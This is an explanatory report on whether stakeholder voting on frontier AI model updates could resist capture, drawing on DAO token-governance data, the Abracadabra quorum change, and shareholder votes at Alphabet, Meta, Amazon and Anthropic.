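# Can stakeholder voting govern frontier AI model updates without capture by concentrated interests?

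## What would stakeholders be voting on, and what counts as capture?

Under stakeholder voting, changes to frontier models, the most capable AI systems, would need approval from people other than the managers of the company that makes them. The voters might be shareholders, users, employees, firms that build products on the models, or members of the public whom the models affect. Companies with shareholders and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) already make large decisions by stakeholder vote and keep detailed records. A DAO's rules run as software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its members usually vote in proportion to their governance tokens, which are tradable crypto assets that carry votes. Both kinds of organisation have a long record of small groups taking control of votes meant to serve many people.

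### The kinds of model update

A deployed AI system can change in at least five ways. The largest change is a new set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Producing them takes months of computing. The developer can also train existing weights further, for instance to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. A third option is to change the system prompt, a text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and can undo the change as quickly. The developer can also edit its behaviour document, which describes how it wants its models to act. Anthropic calls its version a constitution and OpenAI calls its version a Model Spec. Editing this document doesn't change a running model until the developer trains on the new text or gives it to the model in some other way. Finally,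 the developer can retire a model, which takes it away from everyone who relied on it.

If voters approve only new weights, the developer can still change the model's behaviour through the system prompt. If they approve only the behaviour document, the developer still controls the training that is supposed to put it into practice. Whoever decides which updates are large enough to need a vote also holds a good deal of power.

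### Who decides today

The developer decides all five. Its staff train and test the model, its executives approve the release, and its board oversees them to the extent the company's rules provide. The leading developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if they find any, but each company writes its own framework and can amend it.

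Governments have begun to put pressure on this arrangement but have not replaced it. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump described it as morally binding.

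The federal government's own role rests on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which may be well before public release. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing and contains nothing about system prompts, behaviour documents or retirements.

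The process has been less voluntary in practice than on paper. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The think tank, a critic of the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. Because OpenAI agreed to the request, whether the label fits depends on how free the company was to refuse, and it probably was not very free two weeks after the action against Anthropic.

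The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but has not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the range of models it covers among the things outsiders do not know. In early November, the White House declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). That month, unnamed sources told the Associated Press that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). So the developer decides, the executive branch can delay or stop a release, and no user, customer or member of the public has a formal say in either process.

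### The proposal from the DAO world

In 2026 a former executive of the Arbitrum Foundation offered a DAO as a better example. Arbitrum is a network built on the Ethereum blockchain that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum does, and holders of its ARB token govern it. The executive argued that an AI developer can rewrite its model's behaviour document overnight while critics can only complain, and that no current framework protects the public from a company that writes bad principles on purpose. By the executive's account, changing Arbitrum's constitution requires participation by 4.5% of all token holders, a majority in favour and at least 37 days, with every step on a public record. The executive presented this as a procedure for slow and visible revision but did not claim that tokens confer legitimacy, and cited Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens as the example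 for that.

Arbitrum's documents confirm the majority rule but not the other two figures. The 4.5% was a share of tokens, not people. The forum proposal *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* reproduces the old rule, which required 4.5% of votable tokens (all ARB except the Foundation's holdings and unclaimed giveaways) to vote in favour or abstain. That figure was recent, since a 2025 proposal on Tally, a website for DAO voting, had sought to cut it from 5%.

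Arbitrum has since replaced the fixed percentage. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, the quorum, or minimum vote for a valid result, now depends on how many tokens their holders have assigned to a delegate, who may be the holder or someone else. If D is the number of delegated tokens, a constitutional change needs

quorum = min{450 million, max{0.5 × D, 150 million}}.

When the proposal was written, D was 348.61 million ARB, which gives a quorum of about 174 million. The old quorum was roughly 62% of D, so the new rule made constitutional change easier. A participant in the forum debate, cp0x, calculated that 13 delegates could together meet the new quorum.

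The minimum time is now 42 days, counted from an opinion poll that the constitution recommends but does not require. Arbitrum's elected Security Council can also bypass the vote. In an emergency, any nine of its 12 members can change the network's software at once, provided they publish an explanation afterwards. Nine members can also approve routine upgrades without a token vote, although these must still go through the waiting periods. The contrast with AI companies therefore holds for the text of Arbitrum's constitution but only partly for its software, which is more comparable to a model's weights.

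### How a token vote and a shareholder vote run

To upgrade Arbitrum's software by vote, a proposer would normally post the idea on a public forum for a week, then hold a week-long poll, which only an account with at least 500,000 votes can open. A formal proposal requires an account with at least one million delegated tokens. The proposer labels it constitutional or non-constitutional, which determines the quorum. Three days later the software records how many votes each account has, and voting opens for 14 days. To pass, the proposal needs more votes for than against, and enough votes in favour or abstaining to meet the quorum. Votes against do not count towards the quorum, so opposing a proposal cannot help it pass. If a proposal reaches the quorum in the last two days, voting continues for two days from that moment, which gives others time to respond to late votes.

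An approved upgrade then goes through timelocks, which are compulsory delays between approval and execution. It waits eight days on Arbitrum, passes to Ethereum as a message that others have a period to challenge, and waits three more days before the software carries out the change. Users who object can withdraw their money in the meantime. Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, an account by the consultancy Entropy Advisors as of March 2025, reported that the process usually takes about five weeks and often much longer.

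A shareholder vote relies on people and paperwork where a DAO relies on code. In a typical American public company, the board calls the meeting and chooses a record date; whoever owns shares on that date may vote, even after selling them. The company sends out a proxy statement listing the matters to be decided and the board's recommendations. Few shareholders attend the meeting, so nearly all votes are cast by proxy, meaning by someone authorized to vote on the shareholder's behalf. People who hold shares through a broker send the broker their instructions, while those who invest through a fund generally leave the vote to the fund's manager. Elections of directors and votes on mergers have legal force, but shareholder proposals are mostly requests that the board may decline.

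### Three routes to capture

Capture means that a small group controls a collective decision and uses it to benefit itself at the expense of those the vote is meant to serve. The most direct way to gain control is to hold enough votes to decide the outcome, through a founder's shares, an early allocation of tokens or years of purchases.

A group can also use votes that belong to others. Because both systems count holdings on a single date, a person can borrow tokens or shares, vote with them and return them. Vote buying is simpler because the holder keeps the asset and sells only the vote, as has happened on Arbitrum. Either way, the person casting the vote may lose nothing if the decision lowers the asset's value.

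The remaining route works on what happens before or after the votes are counted. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) divides authority in a DAO into six layers: access to the agenda, voting and delegation, decision thresholds, constraints on execution, emergency powers, and dependence on outside services. Only voting and thresholds concern the count. For a model update, controlling the agenda would include choosing which versions go to the voters and writing the test report they read. Whoever runs the servers would control execution.

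A large holder can win a vote without capturing it. For example, if a founder with 60% of the votes approves an urgent security fix, the founder controls the decision, but everyone benefits. Madhwal and colleagues found that in about two-thirds of the 38 DAOs where they could test it, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum, but they warn that this does not imply capture. Showing that a group captured a vote requires evidence that the result would have been different without it, that it gained something the others did not share, and that the others lost as a result. The last condition depends on whom the vote is supposed to serve. A decision that raises a company's profits by exposing outsiders to danger may serve its shareholders well, but it is capture if the vote was meant to protect the public.

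### Why small groups have the advantage

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such groups so often win. When a group obtains something that all its members enjoy, each member receives a share whether or not they helped to secure it. Suppose the total benefit is V, one member's share of it is s, and the time and money needed to secure it are worth C. A member gains by acting alone only if s × V is greater than C. In a small group s may be large enough for someone to act, but in a large group s is tiny, so each member does better by leaving the work to others, even if V is enormous.

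An update might earn one business customer $10 million and cost ten million users $2 each. The users would lose $20 million in total, twice what the customer gains. But few users would spend an afternoon studying the update to save $2, while the customer could sensibly spend millions to get it approved. Giving every user a vote does not change these incentives.

Olson's argument has limits. People vote in national elections although one ballot almost never changes the result, so duty and conviction evidently motivate some of them. Large groups also organise when membership is compulsory, which was Olson's main explanation of large trade unions, or when it brings private benefits, as in farm organisations and professional bodies such as the American Medical Association. Still, studying a technical proposal takes more effort than casting a ballot, and Olson's argument implies that most people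 will not make that extra effort.

### Four tests of a voting rule

Whether a rule resists capture depends on four things, beginning with who holds the votes. Two measures of how concentrated votes are are the Nakamoto coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), both in common use. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together hold more than half of the votes. The HHI is the sum of the squared vote shares, which ranges from near 0 when votes are widely spread to 1 when one voter has them all. If five voters hold 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the Nakamoto coefficient is 2 and the HHI is 0.28.

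Who casts the votes can matter more than who holds the tokens. Someone who votes with 10% of all tokens decides the result if holders cast only 15% in total, because that person has two-thirds of the votes cast.

The third test compares the cost of control with the gain from it. Under Arbitrum's quorum rule, the cost depends on how someone gets the votes. Buying undelegated tokens and delegating them raises the total number of delegated tokens, D, and therefore the quorum. Starting from 349 million delegated tokens, a buyer would need about 349 million more to meet the quorum alone. Someone who rents votes from existing delegates leaves D unchanged and needs only 174 million. Both must also outvote any opposition, and capture is profitable only if the gain exceeds the total cost, minus whatever the buyer recovers by selling the tokens afterwards.

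The last test is whether the result binds anyone. On Arbitrum, the software executes an approved upgrade. At a company, the board can refuse a shareholders' request. An AI developer holds the model's weights and runs the servers, so a vote on an update would be only advisory unless a contract or law obliged the developer to comply.

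## How concentrated are votes in token-governed organisations, and how many people vote?

In most of the DAOs that researchers have measured, a handful of accounts hold most of the voting power, and few of the others vote. How bad this looks depends a good deal on the measure, so a small invented example comes before the real cases.

### How to measure concentration

Imagine a DAO that has issued 10,000 tokens. Holders have delegated 1,000 of them, to themselves or to someone else, and the other 9,000 carry no votes until their owners do the same. Ten delegates share the 1,000 votes:

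| Delegate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 420 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Running total | 420 | 620 | 740 | 820 | 880 | 930 | 960 | 980 | 992 | 1,000 |

Rank the delegates from largest to smallest, and write wᵢ for the votes of delegate i and W for all delegated votes. A delegate's vote share is

sᵢ = wᵢ / W,

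which for A is 420/1,000, or 42%. The top-k share adds up the k largest shares:

C(k) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ.

Here the top-five share is 88%. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders, k, whose combined share of the votes, C(k), is greater than 0.5. It is 2 here because A holds less than half, but A and B together hold 62%.

The HHI squares every share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² = 0.42² + 0.20² + … + 0.008² ≈ 0.245.

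Squaring gives large holders most of the weight, and A alone accounts for 0.176 of the total. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives about 4, so the votes are as concentrated as if four delegates each held a quarter.

None of these measures takes account of the quorum. Madhwal and colleagues therefore use another, the effective quorum coalition, which is the smallest number of the largest delegates who can meet the quorum q between them:

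Q = the smallest k for which w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ ≥ q.

If the quorum is 4% of all tokens issued, q is 400 and A can meet it alone, so Q is 1. A quorum of 600 requires two delegates, and a quorum of 900 requires six. The term "coalition" is purely arithmetical here, so the delegates in one need not have agreed on anything.

Turnout also depends on what one counts. Suppose that only A and J, two of the ten delegates, vote on a proposal, casting 428 votes between them. Turnout is then 20% of delegates, 43% of delegated votes, or 4.3% of tokens issued.

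### What the most recent count found

The invented DAO closely resembles the typical real one in Madhwal and colleagues' data. On 5 October 2026 they collected the records of all 7,864 organisations listed on Tally. Only 3,234 of these had ever put a proposal to a vote. Removing tests and abandoned projects left 2,295, and only 743 of those had a token on a live blockchain. The researchers then dropped organisations whose tokens were each unique, like collectibles, and merged those that shared a token, which left 636.

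The sample then shrank most steeply, because the researchers also wanted to study token prices and could match only 80 of the 636 to a listing at the data provider CryptoCompare. Removing duplicates and mistaken matches left 54, of which 52 had usable records of delegates. Only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year.

The findings therefore describe DAOs whose tokens have a market price and that vote on a blockchain. They leave out organisations that failed and disappeared, and those that vote only on Snapshot, a website that collects votes without recording each one as a blockchain transaction. Nobody knows whether votes would be more or less concentrated in a fuller sample.

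In the results below, the largest delegates' shares are shares of delegated votes, and the two turnout figures are averages over up to 20 recent proposals per DAO.

| Measure | DAOs | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share | 52 | 41.6% | 45.0% | 4.7% to 100% |
| Five largest delegates' share | 52 | 88.7% | 79.6% | 22.2% to 100% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 52 | 97.8% | 88.3% | 39.3% to 100% |
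| HHI | 52 | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.024 to 1 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 52 | 2 | 3.1 | 1 to 15 |
| Accounts voting, as a share of registered delegates | 50 | 3.2% | 8.3% | 0% to 58.9% |
| Votes cast, as a share of token supply | 50 | 4.3% | 9.4% | 0% to 100% |
| Effective quorum coalition | 38 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 to 18 |

The last row covers the 38 DAOs already mentioned. In 24 of them, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. The same was true of 14 of the 23 active DAOs, so dormant projects do not explain the result. The largest delegate could still lose if other delegates voted against them, but most delegates do not vote, and if none of the others do, the largest delegate can win alone.

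Concentration varies widely, and some DAOs do spread their votes, but size does not seem to explain the difference. Among 28 DAOs with actively traded tokens, the more valuable ones had more token holders (a rank correlation of 0.61) and more delegates (0.55), but their votes were hardly any less concentrated (−0.12 for HHI, statistically indistinguishable from zero). A sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect, but the result gives little reason to expect votes to spread out as an organisation gains members.

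### Earlier counts and the Gini coefficient

Earlier research also found high concentration. In 2022 the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported that about 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power in a group of large DAOs. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which the three largest holders controlled 67% of the votes on average.

Other researchers prefer the Gini coefficient, which economists commonly use for inequality of income. It compares every holder with every other:

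G = (the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i and j) / (2n² × the average holding),

where xᵢ is what holder i has and n is the number of holders. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder out of many has everything. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, calculated it for five well-known DAOs, using blockchain records up to June 2025. For voting power it was above 0.94 in all five.

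A Gini coefficient close to 1 may show little more than that many accounts are nearly empty, which is normal on a blockchain, where opening an account is free. The ten delegates in the invented DAO, A to J, have a Gini of 0.57. Adding 990 accounts with no votes raises it to 0.996, although the delegates have exactly the same power as before and the HHI and Nakamoto coefficient don't change.

Messias and Ide report a Gini of 0.99 for three of the DAOs, but the number of delegates needed to reach half of the delegated votes varied widely. It took one delegate in the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain accounts readable names, 13 in the lending service Compound, and 16 in the exchange Uniswap. The Compound and Uniswap figures are near or above the top of the range that Madhwal and colleagues found a year later, so the best-known DAOs are not necessarily typical.

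Part of the concentration comes from the voting rules. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* examines the software of 48 DAOs on Ethereum and identifies three contributors: requiring holders to register tokens before voting, requiring them to lock tokens up, and letting them delegate their votes. Designers introduced all three to improve security or participation.

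### When a large holder's interests differ from everyone else's

In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, the economists Han, Lee and Li (2026) measured votes cast, which can differ from votes held. They collected four years of votes from Snapshot, up to September 2024, for 570 DAOs. On average, the three largest voters cast 68% of the votes. The mean HHI was 0.32, very close to the 0.33 that Madhwal and colleagues found on a different platform two years later. The median number of voters was 28, but the mean was 363 because a few DAOs had many more voters than the rest.

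The economists also modelled when a large holder would use this position against everyone else. Suppose the holder can push through a proposal that brings a private benefit but lowers the value of the whole platform. It pays to do so only if

private benefit > loss on the tokens already held + cost of trading to win the vote.

As the holding grows, the first cost rises and the second falls. For example, suppose a platform is worth $100 million, a proposal would destroy a fifth of that value, and half of all tokens must vote in favour for it to pass. This example assumes that buying a fraction x of the tokens costs an extra $100 million × x², because large orders drive up the price, and it ignores the cost of reselling them.

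- A holder with 10% loses $2 million on those tokens and pays $16 million extra to buy another 40%, for a total of $18 million.
- A holder with 40% loses $8 million and pays $1 million extra to buy another 10%, for a total of $9 million.
- A holder with 90% has no need to buy anything but loses $18 million.

The holder with 40% is the most worrying because it can reach a majority cheaply while others would still bear most of the damage. The median largest delegate, with 41.6% of the votes, is in about the same position, but may own few of the tokens behind those votes and so have even less to lose.

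As the model predicted, the more concentrated the votes were in one week, the more slowly the money deposited on the platform grew in the next, but the relationship weakened as concentration rose and reversed at an HHI of about 0.67. The economists estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in the HHI lowers weekly growth by 3.9 percentage points. That seems too high for a typical DAO, since their own formula for the marginal effect gives about 2 points at the average HHI.

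This correlation also cannot show that large holders caused the slowdown. The economists got similar results when they used token giveaways to predict changes in concentration, but a giveaway may attract deposits directly. Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable link between concentration and the returns on a DAO's token. The model gives good reason to fear large holders, but the evidence that they do measurable harm on average is suggestive at best.

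### What the figures cannot show

These are all counts of accounts, or of delegates as Tally lists them, and one person can control several. If B, C and D in the invented DAO had the same owner, there would be only eight delegates, two of them with about 40% each, and the HHI would be 0.34 instead of 0.245. The published figures may therefore understate concentration.

Counts of token holdings can also overstate concentration, because exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase keep tokens for many customers and each exchange can look like a single enormous owner. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues report in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) that exchanges hold many governance tokens and could technically vote with them, but that researchers had found no case in which they did. Counts of delegated votes mostly avoid this problem because they exclude undelegated tokens.

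Concentration also doesn't show that anyone is working together. A and B hold 62% between them, but if they are rivals, each may keep the other in check. A dozen small accounts may vote as a bloc without changing the HHI. Balietti and colleagues describe studies that found groups of accounts voting alike in MakerDAO, a large lending organisation. Those accounts may have a secret pact or may simply agree, and it is impossible to tell which from the voting record alone.

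A study of 872 DAOs that Balietti and colleagues cite looked at insiders, meaning project owners, administrators, developers and others with a role in running the DAO. In 7.5% of the DAOs, insiders had enough votes on average to decide the outcome by themselves. That share is much smaller than the concentration figures might suggest, although the study misses any insider who votes from an account that nobody has linked to the project.

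### Why so few people vote

Olson's argument applies to most token holders. Someone who owns $500 of tokens and expects a proposal to change their value by 2% has $10 at stake. If this person's vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, the expected gain from voting is one cent, while reading the proposal and the forum debate properly might take an hour. The expected gain is even smaller when one delegate has a very large share of the votes, because a small vote is then less likely to matter.

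Voting on a blockchain means paying for a transaction, which on Ethereum cost about $10 on average in 2021, according to an estimate that Han and colleagues cite in their 2025 review. Snapshot removed this fee, yet the median of 28 voters comes from Snapshot. Many of the DAOs there are small, but lack of attention still seems to limit voting more than lack of money does.

Balietti and colleagues also report that holders with enough votes to change a result rarely use them, so small stakes cannot fully explain low turnout. Some of these holders are probably content with the likely outcome.

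In the studies they review, turnout was 1% to 2% of eligible voters in the latest votes examined, down from earlier years, and under 10% of tokens in Uniswap and Compound. At ordinary companies, turnout is 70% to 80% of shares. The comparison is a little unfair to DAOs, because a DAO's token supply usually includes tokens held in its own treasury, held on exchanges or locked up for founders and investors, and many of these are never used to vote.

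At the median turnout, a newcomer with 4.4% of the token supply could outvote all the regular voters combined. Attackers have exploited turnout this low.

### The quorum dilemma

A quorum is the usual defence against decisions by a tiny minority. In their 2025 review, Han and colleagues explain that a high quorum makes most proposals fail because too few people vote, while a low one lets harmful proposals pass too easily. Quorums vary widely between DAOs. Bancor, an exchange, required 20% for decisions about fees and 35% for changes to its governance. MakerDAO had no quorum, on the theory that every holder would then feel obliged to pay attention.

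Concentrated votes make it harder to choose a quorum. In the invented DAO, A has 420 votes and everyone else has 580 in total. A can meet a quorum of 420 or less alone, and can block any proposal by staying away if the quorum is above 580. A quorum between those figures avoids both problems only if nearly all the other delegates vote whenever A stays away, which they wouldn't do at the typical level of participation.

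Madhwal and colleagues' data suggest that few DAOs set a quorum that is reachable but takes more than one delegate to meet. Existing delegates could meet the quorum in 38 of the 49 DAOs, but in 24 of those a single delegate could meet it alone, leaving 14 that needed at least two. In the other 11, the quorum was higher than all delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated. If a vote on model updates had an unreachable quorum, the developer could not make even a popular safety fix unless the rules allowed it to act without a vote.

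A DAO that cannot reach its quorum will be tempted to lower it, and the people who lower it may be the ones who gain. Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than $6 billion, lowered its quorum in October 2026. It had issued a digital currency called MIM that was meant to stay worth one dollar but had long since lost that value. In late September its managers proposed closing the project and paying MIM holders four cents on the dollar. The proposal failed because holders of SPELL, the project's governance token, cast just over 100 million tokens against a quorum of 3 billion.

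The managers then put the same plan to a second vote with a quorum of 300 million SPELL, worth about $26,000. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that only two accounts voted. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, and an account labelled as the project's treasury cast 296 million. The proposal's author had bought nearly all of the tokens behind those votes shortly before, mostly with money from the same treasury account.

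The managers had a case for changing the quorum, because only about 1 billion SPELL existed by then and the old threshold was three times that. They described the new quorum, 30% of supply, as in line with market standards, and it is far higher than the 4.3% turnout of the median DAO. But they put the new quorum in the same proposal that needed it, and that proposal would have failed again without 296 million votes from the treasury.

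Whoever controlled the treasury account therefore controlled the decision. Whether that amounts to capture depends on where the money went. Harrison reports almost $9 million in unexplained outflows during June and July, and a critic called the first closure plan looting. The project lead had not responded to a request for comment. A bankrupt project may have had no better option than to close.

Snapshot still displays the second vote as rejected, because former team members hold the administrative keys needed to change the quorum there, and the managers say they cannot reach those members. The managers still count the vote as passed. Holders of MIM, who were to receive the four cents, could vote only if they also owned SPELL.

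## Who decides shareholder votes at companies that build AI?

Shareholders vote far more than token holders do, yet they have little say over the leading AI developers. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold enough votes to win almost any ballot. Bodies that investors do not control choose most of Anthropic's board and all of OpenAI's. At companies without a controlling founder, fund managers cast most of the votes on behalf of other people. In this section, "stakeholders" means shareholders, and turnout is measured in shares or votes rather than people.

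### Who turns out

Broadridge handles voting for shares that investors hold through brokers and banks. According to Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025), individuals owned 29% of these shares in the 2025 season and voted 28% of what they owned. Institutions, such as fund managers and pension funds, owned the other 71% and voted 76.6% of it. As a percentage of all the shares, the votes cast were therefore:

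individuals: 0.29 × 0.28 = 8.1%

institutions: 0.71 × 0.766 = 54.4%

Total turnout was 62.5%, about 14 times the median DAO's. Individuals cast 13% of the votes (8.1 of the 62.5 percentage points), less than half their share of ownership.

Individuals and institutions both vote a smaller percentage of their shares than they did in 2021, when individuals voted 30.1% and institutions 83%. Broadridge attributes the decline mainly to smaller institutions that have stopped voting at small companies, so it may not reflect voting at companies as large as Alphabet.

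Turnout among individual shareholders probably rose slightly in 2026. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that they owned 6 billion more shares than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more. The extra votes equal a third of the extra shares, above the previous turnout of 28%. But Broadridge processed 600 billion shares that season, so an extra 6 billion can't have changed the overall picture much.

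Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* (2026) also gives an average quorum of 84%, meaning that 84% of shares were represented at the average meeting. This is much higher than 62.5%, but it can include shares whose owners didn't vote. Brokers may vote on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, for customers who send no instructions, and those shares then count as present.

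### How two founders outvote everyone else at Alphabet

Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others. It also has a third class with no votes at all. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, an analysis of the company's filings, sets out the numbers at the record date:

| Class | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Votes (millions) | Share of votes |
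|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,823.7 | 1 | 5,823.7 | 41.1% |
| B | 835.8 | 10 | 8,357.8 | 58.9% |
| C | 5,456.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Founders and other insiders hold nearly all of Class B. Alphabet (2026) reported in its proxy statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies, that Larry Page held 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%. Their combined 52.7% comes from shares that make up about 6% of the company's stock, not counting any Class C shares they own. BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed, has 2.5% of the votes.

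Alphabet's Nakamoto coefficient is therefore 2, the same as the median DAO's. Its HHI is about 0.14, compared with a DAO median of 0.25, because the votes the founders don't hold are spread among many shareholders. Even together, those shareholders cannot outvote the two founders when the founders agree.

At the annual meeting on 5 June 2026, shareholders elected all ten of the board's nominees, approved all three of its proposals, and rejected all ten proposals from shareholders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) calculates a turnout of 91.3%, and the counts in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) confirm it:

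(12,370.4 million for, against or abstaining + 580.5 million broker non-votes) / 14,181.5 million = 91.3%.

Turnout was 87.2% excluding broker non-votes, which are shares that brokers could vote only on the auditor because their customers sent no instructions. If Class B holders voted all their shares, Class A holders cast 4,012.6 million votes, or 69% of that class. Much of the high turnout therefore comes from insiders who cast ten votes per share.

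One shareholder proposal asked Alphabet to give every share one vote. It received 3,847.3 million votes, or 31.1% of the 12,370.4 million. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so anyone who wants to know what other shareholders thought has to estimate. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every Class B vote went against the proposal and removes them all:

3,847.3 / (12,370.4 − 8,357.8) = 95.9%.

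Removing the Class B holders is not the same as giving them one vote per share, however. In that case their 835.8 million shares would still count against the proposal, and support would be

3,847.3 / (4,012.6 + 835.8) = 79.4%.

The proposal passes either way, but the distinction changes the result on executive pay. The analysis lists the advisory vote on pay as one that equal voting would have reversed, because support falls from 80.8% to 40.7% when Class B votes are excluded. If Class B shares had instead carried one vote each and still backed the board, the pay plan would have passed narrowly, with 50.9% support.

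### Votes on AI

Four of the proposals at Alphabet concerned AI directly. The table applies the same three counts to them, with the assumption that all Class B shares voted against:

| Proposal | As counted | One vote per A or B share | Without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.2% | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |
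| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

All four proposals fail however the votes are counted. The founders' votes widened the margins but did not cause the defeats, because most of the other shareholders who voted also did not support the proposals. The audit committee proposal may have had some effect before the vote. Alphabet created a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it as a reason to reject the proposal.

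The results at Meta's May 2026 meeting were similar. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, had 60.8% of the votes, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). A proposal for a report on the use of data in AI received 10.2%. *Meta AGM Results*, a post by a newsletter writer known as Mr. CorpGov, estimates that it would have received 32.9% without Zuckerberg's votes. A proposal on data protection and AI chatbots received 6.6%, or an estimated 21.3% without his votes, and one to end the dual-class share structure received 26.5%, or an estimated 85.2% without his votes.

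The two percentages for the AI data proposal imply that Zuckerberg, who held 60.8% of the voting power, cast about 69% of the votes on it, because many other shareholders did not vote. Such estimates are approximate. Another proposal would have made them unnecessary by requiring Meta to publish results by share class. *Meta AGM Results* puts support for that proposal among shareholders other than Zuckerberg at 64.7%, while Glass Lewis describes it as close to a majority.

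Amazon is a useful comparison because it has only one class of voting shares. A proposal there for a council of workers to advise on AI won almost no votes. The highest support for any AI proposal at the three companies was 18.4%, for a proposal that Amazon report on how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets. Glass Lewis reports that average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026.

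The pattern extends beyond these companies. In *2026 Proxy Season Review*, Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026) counted 24 proposals about AI in the first half of 2026, of which 15 reached a vote and none passed. Average support for proposals about AI's effects on energy, water, climate targets and data practices ranged from 10% to 22%, depending on the subject. Proposals about new oversight bodies or responsible AI in general got 0% to 4% when they reached a vote. Investors seem more willing to ask for information about effects they can see than to tell a board how to supervise its technology.

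### Why shareholders rarely vote on a product

Even a majority vote for the shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta would not have changed an AI model at either company. The Meta proposal, whose text appears in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, was a request for an annual report on the risks of using outside data improperly, and the board could have ignored it. It included no request to withdraw a model, retrain one or delay a release.

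Under American company law, directors run the business. SEC Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders place proposals on the company's ballot, but the company can leave out those that deal with ordinary business. A change to a system prompt would almost certainly count as ordinary business, and most other model updates probably would too.

Shareholders have more power over mergers than over model releases. In 2025, shareholders of the data-centre company Core Scientific voted down a takeover by CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers. Two Seas Capital, an investor with 6.2% of the shares, had campaigned against the price. Shareholders could stop the sale because the law required their approval, which it does not require for releasing a model.

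Advisory proposals may also become rarer. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot. Amazon then sought to exclude seven proposals from its 2026 ballot, and none reached a vote. The year before, it had tried to exclude twelve, and four reached a vote.

The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) goes further by proposing to repeal the rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own documents. It would also give companies more freedom to use the proxies they hold to vote on proposals they left off the ballot, although individual shareholders could opt out. The repeal is still a proposal, and on 1 December 2026 McRitchie published talking points in *Lobby Day* (2026) for people lobbying Congress to oppose it.

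### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune described the planned structure that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a jointly owned company.

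On those matters, that one share outvotes all the others combined, 50.1% to 49.9%. The Nakamoto coefficient is therefore 1, although seven people must agree among themselves on how to cast the vote. Their control ends once the number of them in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so the rules for amending it matter as much as the choice of trustees.

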